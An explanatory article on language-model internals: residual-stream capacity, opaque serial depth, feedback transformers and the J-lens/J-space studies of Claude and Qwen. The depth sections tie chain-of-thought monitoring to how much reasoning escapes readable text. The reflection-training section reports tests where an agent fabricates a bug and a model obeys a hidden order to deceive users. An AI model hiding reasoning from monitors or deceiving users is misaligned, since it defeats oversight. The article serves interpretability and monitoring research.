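By this count, one state of the stream can carry nearly 4,000 times as much as one token. Both figures are upper limits. A token that the model gave a 50% probability carries only one bit, because it rules out half of the possibilities.

The internal figures are far more inflated. Each layer's state is mostly a copy of the previous layer's with something added, so the total for all 32 layers counts much of the same information repeatedly. Within a single state, many possible bit patterns would never occur, and many differences between patterns don't affect what the model does.

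Wang and colleagues rebuilt approximations of a model's stored keys and values on four solutions to mathematics problems. The rebuilt vectors were off by about 1.2% of their length, but the most likely next token was the same at 99.88% of positions. An efficient code needs at most about log₂(1/0.012), or 6.4 bits per number, to describe a vector to within 1.2%. If errors of that size had as little effect in a state of width 4,096, roughly 26,000 of its 65,536 bits would be enough to preserve nearly all of these next-token predictions.

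That is still only an upper limit. The vectors that Kuratov and colleagues found by search stored about 18,000 bits of text from novels on average. Single-pass compression can fit about ten tokens into a vector, which is at most 170 bits, or ten times the capacity of one token. The amount that components exchange through a state in normal use probably lies somewhere between these two figures.

Each sampled token carries at most about 17 bits, but tokens accumulate. A chain of thought with 1,000 tokens could carry up to 17,000 bits, all of which stay available to later positions.

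### Serial depth

The number of layers also limits how many steps a model can take in sequence in one pass. Suppose a text contains hundreds of statements such as "A points to F" and "F points to C", and the model has to follow 500 of them in order. If each lookup takes one layer and needs the result of the one before, a 60-layer model can follow at most 60 in one pass. It can continue by writing its intermediate result as a new token, which enters at the first layer and passes through all 60 layers again.

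Counting layers is only a rough guide, because a network can sometimes shorten a chain by working on several parts of it at once. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) therefore borrows a measure from complexity theory. Depth is the length of the longest chain of elementary operations in which each needs the result of the one before, when any number of operations can happen at the same time. Adding 4,096 numbers has a depth of 12, since one can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain that doesn't pass through something people can read, such as a token. The paper's upper bounds for the Gemma 3 models range from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Complexity theorists widely believe that some problems have no shallow solution, however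 much a network does in parallel.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, refine the definition and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer,

depth ≈ L(4·log₂d + log₂S + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the width and S the length of the text, with each logarithm rounded up. (They permit different elementary operations, so their figures are not directly comparable with the earlier bounds.) For 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, the result is 2,496. Doubling the number of layers doubles it, while doubling the width adds only 5%. A wider stream can hold more at each step but hardly lengthens the chain of steps. Depth has also grown slowly. Sheffield and colleagues put every open model that reasons in text below 17,000, and OpenAI's chief scientist has said that GPT-6 Astra's computation is less than twice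 as deep as GPT-4's.

A standard transformer therefore has to write out any computation that needs more sequential steps than its layers allow. This is one of the main arguments for monitoring models by reading their chain of thought. The text may still not contain everything, because attention heads at a new position can retrieve unwritten results stored at earlier positions.

### Feeding deep states back to shallow layers

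Wang and colleagues gave results from the top layers a way back to the bottom that doesn't go through text. In a standard transformer, the program uses the final state at each position to choose a token and then discards it. Their full-bandwidth transformer also feeds that state into the bottom layer at the next position:

input at t = (Aʰ·hₜ₋₁) ⊙ σ(Aᵉ·eₜ)

Here hₜ₋₁ is the final state at the previous position, eₜ is the embedding of the token just chosen, and Aʰ and Aᵉ are learned matrices. σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so the token controls how much of each part of the old state gets through. The model still produces ordinary text, and the extra step adds less than 1% to the computation per token.

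Training is harder because each position now depends on the final state of the one before, so the model can't process a whole text in parallel. Wang and colleagues approximated the feedback with repeated passes over the text, each using the final states from the previous pass shifted by one position. To save computation, they trained in the usual way for the first 75% of the tokens and only then added the extra passes.

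The experiments used probes to check whether the feedback gives the bottom layer access to more information. In one task, the model read a required count and a completed count, followed by up to 256 irrelevant updates and a colon. The probe predicted from the vector at the colon whether the two counts matched. In a standard transformer, the input vector at the colon is the same in every example, so a probe there does no better than chance, and the answer becomes readable only after several layers. With feedback from one previous position, the probe was 99.6% accurate at the input. It reached 100% on a second task, which required remembering whether a variable started as 0 or 1. When the model had to track eight variables that changed repeatedly, a single step of feedback helped less, and feedback throughout the sequence worked best.

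Task scores are a better test of whether the model uses this information. These are the percentages for models with one billion parameters after instruction tuning:

| Test | Standard, 400 billion tokens | Feedback model, feedback off | Feedback on | Feedback on, prompt read twice | Standard, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 68.4 | 68.1 | 70.7 | 73.1 | 70.1 |
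| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 46.4 | 45.4 | 49.0 | 48.8 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 44.9 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 40.3 | 40.2 | 41.4 | 42.3 | 41.9 |

The feedback model was trained on 400 billion tokens, with about 1.5 times the usual computation. With feedback off, it scored about the same as the standard model trained on the same number of tokens, so the training did little harm. Turning feedback on, with the same weights, added between 0.7 and 3.6 points. Having the model read the prompt twice usually added more, but this also gives it extra processing, so the gain is not due to the wider channel alone.

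Before instruction tuning, the models also tended to write shorter solutions with feedback on, possibly because they were carrying intermediate results in the state instead of the text. The effect was weaker after tuning on solutions written in the ordinary way.

A standard model that writes 1,000 tokens passes through its layers 1,000 times in sequence, so adding feedback doesn't increase the total depth. But the standard model can only send information back to the bottom layer through a token, while the design by Sheffield and colleagues can send back the full vector. Their design would therefore multiply the opaque depth of such a run by about a thousand.

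The sampled token is evidently a bottleneck, since widening the return path improved the results. But replacing 17 bits with a vector of 1,536 numbers improved them by only a few points. One likely reason is that a standard model can already get most of the information it uses from the stored past and recompute some of the rest. Another is that these models had only a few passes of feedback in training and may not have learned to use the channel well. Wang and colleagues expect larger models to benefit more, because their final states contain the results of more layers, but they have not tested any above one billion parameters.

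## Which contents of the stream can the model report and reason with?

To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model has to work out that the country is France. That word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so if the model answers in one pass, "France" has to stay in the residual stream until later layers use it. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda (2026) argues that we should expect such intermediate results to share a common format. Nanda leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and wrote the review at Anthropic's invitation.

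When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves basketball, Chicago and much else at the "Jordan" token, before the rest of the text shows which fact is needed. Many names can lead to "basketball" and many later circuits might use it, so it is efficient for all of them to represent it with the same direction in a given layer. A concept that only one circuit writes and only one other reads does not need a shared direction. By this argument, a shared working memory would exist alongside narrow channels like those between attention heads in GPT-2 small.

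*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents evidence that Anthropic's Claude models have a memory whose contents they can report and reason with. Gurnee and colleagues first looked for contents of the stream that a model could put into words, then tested whether the model also reasons with them.

### The Jacobian lens

If we add a small vector δ to the stream at layer ℓ and position t, the final state at position t′ changes by approximately

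(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) · δ.

The matrix in brackets is a Jacobian. It has d rows and d columns, and it is different for every text and every pair of positions. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, similar to those in the model's training data:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all texts, all t, and all t′ ≥ t.

To read a state, they multiply it by this average and then treat the result as if it were the model's final state:

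lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h)).

Here W is the unembedding matrix, norm is the usual normalisation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked tokens are the words that the state disposes the model to say, now or later, on average across contexts. This is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The row of WJ_ℓ that belongs to "France" is also a direction in the stream, the J-lens vector for "France" at layer ℓ. (For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they stopped the calculation one layer before the end, because including the last layer sometimes added noise.)

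Averaging favours directions with consistent effects. If a direction raises the score of "France" by 2 in every context, its average effect is 2. If another direction raises the score by 10 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 10 in the rest, its average effect is zero, although it matters more in each one. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, express this as a product. For a direction v of length one,

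‖Jv‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v),

where a is the average size of the effect, and the other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure its consistency across later positions and across contexts. In four open models, J-lens directions had more consistent effects than random directions.

None of the three factors depends on how much the stream varies along v, so the J-lens can select directions that account for very little of the stream's variance. Ostrow and colleagues warn that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians it averages. The J-lens therefore doesn't reliably describe what a direction does on a particular prompt, which researchers have to establish by intervening.

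### Two older lenses

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix directly to an intermediate state, which is equivalent to replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix. It assumes that middle layers represent words along the same directions as the last layer. The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens on a prompt whose answer, "red", depended on identifying Mars. The top J-lens tokens in successive layers were "color", "Mars" and "red". The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but meaningless fragments in the lower ones. The tuned lens gave "red" from about 38% of the way through the model and never ranked "Mars" first.

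Nanda explains that the tuned lens skips ahead because it learns what usually follows from a state, including results that later layers have not yet computed. A Jacobian instead measures the effect of a slight increase in one direction, which leaves little room for later layers to compute anything new from it.

The tuned lens predicted the next token best of the three lenses, and the J-lens predicted it worst. But the J-lens was best at recovering known intermediate concepts on all six sets of test prompts, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. On two-hop questions, which require one unstated step, removing the J-lens directions changed the output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions. Most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens comes from including effects on later tokens, since versions restricted to the current token did only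 slightly better than the logit lens.

### The J-space

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of all sums of at most k J-lens vectors, each multiplied by a non-negative number. They usually set k to 25 or less. Using the whole linear subspace spanned by the J-lens vectors instead would exclude nothing, because a model's vocabulary has more tokens than its stream has dimensions and the vectors together can span the whole stream.

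The J-space is not a linear subspace. For example, if three J-lens vectors lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and k is 1, the J-space is three rays from the origin. A linear subspace contains the sum of any two of its points and the negative of each. Here, the sum of nonzero points from two different rays lies on none of the three rays, and neither does the negative of any nonzero point. With larger k, the rays become cones, one for each possible choice of k vectors.

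The J-space part of a state is the point in the J-space closest to that state. A search algorithm finds it approximately. In Sonnet 4.5, this part never accounts for more than 10% of the variance. The choice of k is somewhat arbitrary. In an experiment described on a forum, Viswanath found that a model's ability to report concepts grew smoothly as the space included more directions.

The lens also works only in some layers. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the top tokens are mostly uninterpretable, and in the last few layers they are simply the next token. Most of the experiments below therefore intervene in all or part of the range from 38% to 92% of the way through the model.

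### Reporting a concept and holding one in mind

The experiment in which Sonnet 4.5 named rugby instead of soccer was one of many across fourteen categories, such as animals and countries. Before each swap, the replacement was never among the model's ten most likely answers, but the swap reliably moved it towards the top.

Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. They then added a single J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", throughout the user's message. The model named the added concept in most trials but did not say "lightning" earlier in its reply, so the vector does not simply force the model to say a word.

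They also asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top J-lens token in several layers was "orange". When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared and then, in later layers, "seven". These readings are weaker evidence of deliberate control than they seem, because on both kinds of task merely mentioning the concept or expression put the target in the J-space on most trials, and an instruction to focus on it added only a little. Telling the model that the concept or expression was irrelevant reduced the target's presence, though not to zero.

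In a better test, researchers asked the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python. They measured the J-lens score for "python" and the output of a programming-language probe with its J-space component removed. They ran similar tests on tense, part of speech and capitalisation, with 24 examples of each. The instruction typically raised the J-lens score by several standard deviations but changed the probe's output by no more than about one. Text that actually had the property changed the probe's output by three to six standard deviations. The instruction therefore changed the J-space representation but had little effect on the model's other representation of the text.

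### Unspoken steps in reasoning

The J-lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output, so their effect on its reports is unsurprising. They also carry concepts the model uses that never appear in its output, which was less predictable.

One test used a rhyming couplet whose first line was "The soldier marched into the night". Before writing the second line, Sonnet 4.5 already had "fight" in its J-space, and it wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". This also changed the word before the rhyme, so the model was using the planned word to choose the words that led up to it.

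On 50 two-hop questions, swapping the unstated concept for another changed the model's top choice to the answer that fits the new concept in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Nanda considers the rival explanation that the model never takes an intermediate step. It might work out in parallel that the answer relates to France and is a capital city, then add the two directions to get "Paris". Swapping "France" would work because its vector resembles the one for "Paris". If so, swapping the country and swapping the answer should be about equally effective in the same layers. But in Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which Nanda accepts as evidence against this explanation.

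Arithmetic gives even clearer evidence of separate steps. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the J-lens ranking in successive layers of Opus 4.5. The researchers then changed each number using differences between average activations, without the J-lens, and each change altered the answer at about the layer where the J-lens had shown that number. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 made 70 (63 + 7) much more likely, and replacing 21 with 63 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) more likely. The same number led to different answers depending on which step it replaced, so the swap was not just making the model output a particular number.

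### The J-space part of a concept and the rest

These swaps show that J-lens vectors can change an answer, but they don't show that the J-space matters more than the rest of the stream. To compare the two, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without the J-lens and split each into its J-space part and the remainder.

For the report experiment, they recorded the state just before the model answered "Tell me about" a concept, and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. The J-space part had a median of only 6–7% of the variance. For two-hop reasoning, they averaged states over prompts that implied the same concept through different clues, and the J-space part had roughly 10–15%. They then repeated the swaps with each part separately:

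| Swap | Report: new item in the top five | Two-hop: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with re-entry blocked | 0% | 6% |

For the last row, Gurnee and colleagues held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values in every layer, so later layers could not write the new concept back into the J-space. They conclude that the remainder affects these tasks mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space.

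The two-hop result is more informative than the gap in reports, which follows partly from how the lens selects its directions. But the blocking test holds the coordinates at their original values, which also keeps the old concept active, so the model receives "France" through the J-space and "China" through the remainder. The remainder may therefore have some influence of its own, and the fall from 28% to 6% may show only that the J-space prevails when the two conflict.

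### One swap for many questions

If a concept in the J-space is available to many circuits, swapping it for another should change the model's answer to any question about it. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in the J-space on prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and each time the model gave the answer for China.

The full test had 16 kinds of question, four each about countries, months, animals and number words, with 12 swaps for each kind. The new answer became the model's top choice in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101.

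The averages cover a wide range of success rates. At normal strength, swaps of countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and swaps of number words in none. Swaps mostly failed where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or it may represent them in the same working memory along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors. The J-space can carry numbers in some tasks, since swapping them changed the answers in the longer arithmetic problem. These results are strong evidence of a common format for countries, but only weak evidence of one for concepts in general.

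### Tasks that do not depend on the J-space

The same information can pass through the J-space in one task and bypass it in another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in various languages and swapped the name of the language in the J-space while the model read the question. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model identified a Spanish passage as French. Its answer for a famous author in that language changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, and its answer for the currency used before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc.

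But after the swap, the model still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly every answer that required naming the language or reasoning about it, but left the other two tasks largely unaffected.

The name of the language appeared in the J-space about equally often in all four tasks, so finding a concept there doesn't show that the model is using it for the current task.

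In another case, line length entered the J-space only when the researchers asked the model about it. When a model continues text that has line breaks at a fixed width, it has to track the length of each line. No numbers appeared in the J-space while it did this, and swapping numbers did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and a swap from the forties to the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the same swap changed "F" to "S".

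The model can also apparently need a concept in the J-space to avoid naming it, but not to name it. In 63 items, a sentence implied a concept such as France without naming it. Removing that concept's J-lens vector from the earlier workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name it. But when the model had to name a different country, it wrongly said "France" about five times as often.

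Gurnee and colleagues describe tasks that bypass the J-space as "automatic" and those that need it as flexible or deliberate. This distinction risks becoming circular, because they also suggest that automatic processing could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space. They have no way to predict whether an arbitrary new task will depend on it.

### Removing the J-space

To see which abilities depend on the J-space more broadly, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position in a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation did not just delete the word the model was about to write. The strongest version, which covered the most layers, reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to almost zero but changed predictions of ordinary text much less.

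They then tested the effect of ablation on fourteen tasks. Even the strongest ablation had almost no effect on classifying sentiment, judging grammar, finding the odd one out, answering multiple-choice questions or extracting answers from a passage. But it lowered Sonnet 4.5's performance to well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5 on two-hop questions, trivia questions, analogies, summaries, translation, decoding a Caesar cipher and writing sonnets.

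Scores fell mostly on tasks that made the model compose an answer and held up mostly on tasks that let it choose a label or copy a phrase. This division doesn't closely match the one between automatic and deliberate tasks. Trivia questions and many multiple-choice questions both test factual recall, but only the trivia scores fell. The ablation left in place the words the model was about to write but could still remove words it had planned for later, so some of the damage may be to composition rather than reasoning.

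Results on school mathematics problems are harder to explain this way. The ablation did much less harm when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, even though a written solution requires far more composition. This suggests that the written steps partly substitute for the J-space.

Ablation also changed how Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 wrote about experience. When asked to narrate their stream of consciousness, they usually wrote in terms of thoughts and feelings. With the J-space ablated in the earlier workspace layers, they described their processing fluently but in a detached, mechanical way, while changes of the same size in other directions had little effect. Their descriptions of what someone experiences when opening a letter from a long-lost acquaintance became detached in the same way. The J-space therefore seems to support descriptions of experience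 in general, and the result doesn't show that a model's descriptions of its own experience are accurate.

### Training a model on what it would say

If a model reasons with concepts it is disposed to put into words, changing what it would say in a situation should also change how it acts there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

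The researchers had Haiku 4.5 work on 10,000 tasks and stopped it at a random turn in each. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To get target answers for training, they gave Haiku 4.5 twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave, and asked it to apply the relevant ones to the task. They then trained the model to give these answers without the principles. The training did not directly reward or correct the model's actions in the tasks.

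Nobody asked the trained model to reflect during the tests. In one test, it had to summarise the progress of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and then planted one. In the other, it played a professional whose instructions contained a hidden order to deceive the user. Another language model scored the responses from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest):

| Average dishonesty score | Original model | Original, ablated | Trained model | Trained, ablated |
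|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden order to deceive | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" became more active in the J-space after training. In the first test, ablating the J-lens vectors for 176 such words removed most of the improvement without affecting the original model. In the second test, the ablation covered 63 words. This result is much weaker than it looks because the ablation also made the original model more dishonest, so the difference between the two models shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25.

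Nanda likes the technique but considers it weak evidence for the paper's main claims, since various theories of how language models work could have suggested it. Nanda also trusts interventions less when researchers judge them by long passages of sampled text, because an intervention may only make the model less likely to write a certain word, and the missing word then changes everything it writes afterwards. This could apply here, since a model that is less likely to write "honest" may also be less likely to start an honest admission. The two-hop and arithmetic swaps mostly avoid the problem because the answer comes immediately after the intervention.

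### Replications on open models

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. They averaged Jacobians over only 25 texts. This should make little difference, because Gurnee and colleagues found that even 10 texts gave a better lens than either older method.

Nanda concludes that the core claims replicated. The individual results are mixed:

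- Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported.
- Instructions to hold a concept in mind had moderate success.
- The tests on multilingual prompts and misspelled words replicated.
- The test on word associations had poor scores, but Nanda counts it as a success because the task accepted only one answer and related words ranked highly.
- On two-hop questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept.
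- The poetry and arithmetic tests failed.

The failures may be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen's more limited abilities. Nanda suspects that the two-hop questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are related. So the rival explanation that the timing test ruled out in Claude is still possible in Qwen. The replication is therefore stronger evidence that the J-lens can read some hidden concepts than that models reason with them.

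The team also found that Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", which are single tokens in Qwen's vocabulary, appeared in the J-space when the model read puns, crossword clues and lines that might or might not be poetry. Steering against these tokens made the model less likely to recognise the pun or genre, although ablating them had little effect. Nanda calls these results preliminary, but they suggest that the J-space can represent the task the model is performing as well as the facts it is using.

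Others have also tried the method on open models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) repeats eleven families of the original experiments on three models, including Ouro and Huginn, which apply the same layers several times. The models succeeded at different families, depending on how they were trained to interact and not on their size. According to AXR Lab's *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory*, Erik Hoel objects that open models do not show a clear division into early, workspace and final layers when analysed with Anthropic's code. Nanda's team did find these groups of layers in Qwen, but they overlapped and were less distinct than in Claude.

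### Influence from outside the J-space

Part of what lies outside the J-space may be working memory that the J-lens misses. The lens has one vector per token, so it can represent "photosynthesis" only through a fragment such as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for whole words. To get a word's vector, they averaged the model's state at the end of many passages that the word would naturally complete, then corrected for what the states for all words had in common. When the model was asked the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping Tchaikovsky's vector for Beethoven's changed its answer from Russian to German. Swapping the J-lens vectors for the opening fragments of the two names did not have this effect.

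Other computations seem to bypass the J-space even when suitable tokens exist. In the arithmetic problem, swapping the 4 or the 17 in Sonnet 4.5's J-space had almost no effect on the answer. The model apparently does the first addition elsewhere and puts only the result, 21, into the J-space.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which the J-space part of a state had almost no effect on a decision. Without any intervention, the model's acceptance rate was 46.7%. Swapping only the J-space part left the rate between 45.0% and 46.7%, whether that part included 5 J-lens vectors or 200. Swapping only the remainder lowered it to zero, the same as swapping the whole state. The J-lens tokens at that position included "but", "incorrectly" and "instead", which could have seemed to explain the decision even though the J-space part barely affected it.

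## How much do the reportable contents hold, and how widely are they read?

In global workspace theory, a workspace holds only a little at a time, and many processors read its contents. The swaps and ablations in Claude show how the model uses its J-space, but not how much the J-space can hold or how many components read it. Gurnee and colleagues investigated both, mostly in Sonnet 4.5. Nanda accepts their paper's central claims but is less convinced by this part, and suspects that some of the results have other explanations or won't hold in other models.

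### Where the J-space begins and ends

To find out where J-lens vectors carry meaningful content, Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and checked whether tokens with similar vectors at one layer also had similar vectors at another. The layers fell into three blocks: roughly the first third of the model, a long middle block and a short one at the end. Four other statistics change at about the same boundaries, which lie 38% and 92% of the way through the model:

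| Statistic | Early layers | Middle layers | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top J-lens tokens include the model's predicted next token | Almost never | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| How sharply the scores peak on a few tokens (excess kurtosis) | Near zero | High | Falls |
| How often the top token stays the same at nearby positions | Near chance | Well above chance | Falls towards chance |
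| Share of the stream's dimensions that the J-lens vectors span | Small | Large | Larger still |

In the middle block, which Gurnee and colleagues call the workspace layers, the J-space holds concepts that persist from one token to the next and usually differ from the word the model is about to write.

All these measurements depend on the J-lens, so the early layers may seem empty only because the lens fails to detect their contents. The average Jacobian has to relate those layers to a distant final state, and the J-lens vectors there are concentrated in a small subspace. Gurnee and colleagues leave this possibility open. They also say that they chose the late boundary after looking at the statistics and have no principled way to separate intermediate results from imminent output. The boundaries are less sharp in some other models, such as Qwen, where Nanda's team saw four or five bands.

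### Counting active directions

To count the J-lens vectors active in a state, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the state from a growing number of them, all with positive weights. They stopped when adding another J-lens vector improved the reconstruction less than adding another vector from an equally large set of random directions. They call the number of vectors at that point the occupancy.

The random set is needed because some directions in any large set will fit a given vector by chance. At width 4,096, the best of 100,000 random directions accounts for about half a percent of a vector's squared length, and the best 25 together account for almost 9%.

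Occupancy was near zero in the first third of the model and had a median of about 25 in the workspace layers, though it varied with context. At the median occupancy, the J-lens vectors explained at most 10% of the state's variance beyond what the random directions explained.

A small share of the variance doesn't imply a small influence, because later components can have large weights for a weak signal. Gurnee and colleagues traced influence directly, by building graphs of how J-lens vectors at one layer affect those at the next and finally the output. Most of the influence on the output came from outside the J-space.

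Most of the features the model can represent also lie outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues took feature directions from sparse autoencoders trained without the J-lens and checked whether each one pointed mainly towards a few J-lens vectors. After they excluded features that simply promote the next word, at most about 15% of the rest passed at any layer. One feature that passed represents limits in general and is active on phrases such as "strictly positive". The features with the weakest connection to the J-space mostly did low-level bookkeeping, such as marking the first digit of a page range in a citation.

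### Lists of words

Twenty-five active directions may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model had read only the word "shark" in a list, its top J-lens tokens included "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". Different spellings or translations of a word can also have separate vectors.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore gave the model lists of 80 words separated by commas and read the J-space at each comma. They counted a word as present if it ranked among the top 25 J-lens tokens in any workspace layer. (This 25 is a cut-off they chose, not the occupancy.)

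When the words in the list were unrelated, about six of those listed so far were present at a time, mostly the most recent, and this number stayed flat as the list grew. Only one or two were present at any single layer, so the model seems to hold different words in different layers. When the words all came from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 were present after the first few items, including words that had not yet appeared. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model was representing the category through the vectors of its members rather than storing 80 separate words.

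These numbers depend on the counting method. The count can reach 80 words with a top-25 cut-off because it covers the whole workspace band, which includes 14 of the 25 sampled layers and so has 350 places. A looser cut-off would raise the count of unrelated words and a stricter one would lower it, so "six words" is not a fixed capacity. The contrast between related and unrelated lists remained when Gurnee and colleagues varied the cut-off. The count also leaves out words that just miss the top 25 because associates of a recent word, such as "whale" after "shark", rank above them.

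The number of active directions, the variance they contribute and the number of ideas they represent are different quantities. Suppose a state represents "animals" through 20 J-lens vectors. Doubling the strength of all 20 quadruples the variance they contribute, but there are still 20 directions and one idea. Replacing them with the vectors for 20 unrelated words leaves the number of directions the same but raises the number of ideas from one to 20. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the 25 directions are best understood as a single "state of mind", not as dozens of independent contents. They note that most estimates of human working memory capacity are three or four items.

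Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long point out that the J-lens can also undercount concepts, because it misses those with no single-token name. So a low count of J-lens vectors doesn't prove that capacity is low.

### When the topic changes

When a list switched from animals to colours, the animals left the J-space almost at once, and colour words dominated the top J-lens tokens after a single colour. Gurnee and colleagues saw the same pattern in lists made of four blocks of 20 words. Each category appeared at the start of its block, stayed until the next block began, and disappeared within a few words. Individual words could remain long after the model had read them, so the new category, rather than the passage of time, cleared the old words.

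This looks like competition for limited space, but a model with plenty of room might also clear the animal words, because they are of little use for predicting the next colour. Attention heads can also still retrieve information about a word from earlier positions after it has left the J-space at the latest comma.

### Two tasks at once

A better test of competition is to have the model represent two things at once while both remain relevant. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to copy a sentence while concentrating on two unrelated things, either citrus fruits and farm animals or citrus fruits and the calculation 3² − 2.

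The two concepts hardly interfered with each other. At positions where one was among the top ten J-lens tokens, the other was too 46% of the time, compared with 53% expected by chance, based on prompts that gave each instruction separately. But a concept and the answer to the sum shared a position only 9% of the time, compared with 29% by chance. In one example, the fruit appeared while the model was writing the middle of "crookedly" and the answer appeared at the next word, "on".

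Taking turns in this way moderately reduced how often the answer appeared in the J-space. The answer reached the top five J-lens tokens somewhere in the copied sentence in 95% of trials when the sum was the only extra task, but in 72% when the model also had to think about a concept. Dehaene and Naccache take this as a sign of limited capacity, though they consider it unclear whether the limit resembles the human one. The experiment only measured whether the answer appeared in the J-space, so it doesn't show how often the model would have answered wrongly.

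A simple shortage of space doesn't explain these results well, because it should also have made two unrelated concepts exclude each other. The conflict seems to arise when the model has to compute something while holding a concept. The two jobs may need the same components, or the model may have learned to do them at different tokens.

### A sharp switch between two countries

In the neuronal version of global workspace theory, a stimulus enters the workspace through "ignition", a sudden, all-or-nothing amplification. Near the threshold, the same stimulus sometimes triggers ignition and sometimes fades. Dehaene and Naccache wrote in their first draft that Gurnee and colleagues had not demonstrated anything like this, and proposed giving the model inputs of graded strength. Gurnee and colleagues then added an experiment along these lines.

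They replaced the embedding of one word with a mixture of two,

(1 − α)e_B + αe_A,

where e_A and e_B are the embeddings of two countries. At α = 0 the model receives country B, and at α = 1 it receives country A. They used 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". At each layer, they measured how far the state had moved from its value for B towards its value for A:

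share = (h_α − h_B)·(h_A − h_B) / |h_A − h_B|².

In the early layers, the share rose smoothly with α. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched sharply between them at a threshold. This measurement doesn't use the J-lens, so it is independent evidence that something changes near the start of the workspace layers.

Gurnee and colleagues measured how much α had to increase to move the share from 10% to 90%. A state that followed the mixture exactly would need an increase of 0.8. Both inside and outside the J-space, the required increase fell steeply between about 21% and 42% of the way through the model, so most of the sharpening happened before the workspace layers began. The J-space part switched somewhat more sharply and reached its final sharpness earlier.

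With the mixture that was most ambiguous on average for each pair of countries, most trials had a share near one half in the early layers. About halfway through the model, the J-space part of the state was close to one country or the other in most trials, while the rest of the state was still between the two in many of them. Further into the workspace layers, both parts were close to one country or the other.

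These results show the threshold and split outcomes that ignition predicts, but they may reflect a more general property of transformers. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found regions of the residual stream where small changes to the state hardly affect the model's output, separated by boundaries where they affect it a great deal. The regions become more distinct with training and in larger models, and similar prompts tend to fall in the same region. A network with such regions could turn a mixture of two countries into one of them without having a workspace. The regions might also help remove interference by pushing a slightly wrong state back towards a familiar one.

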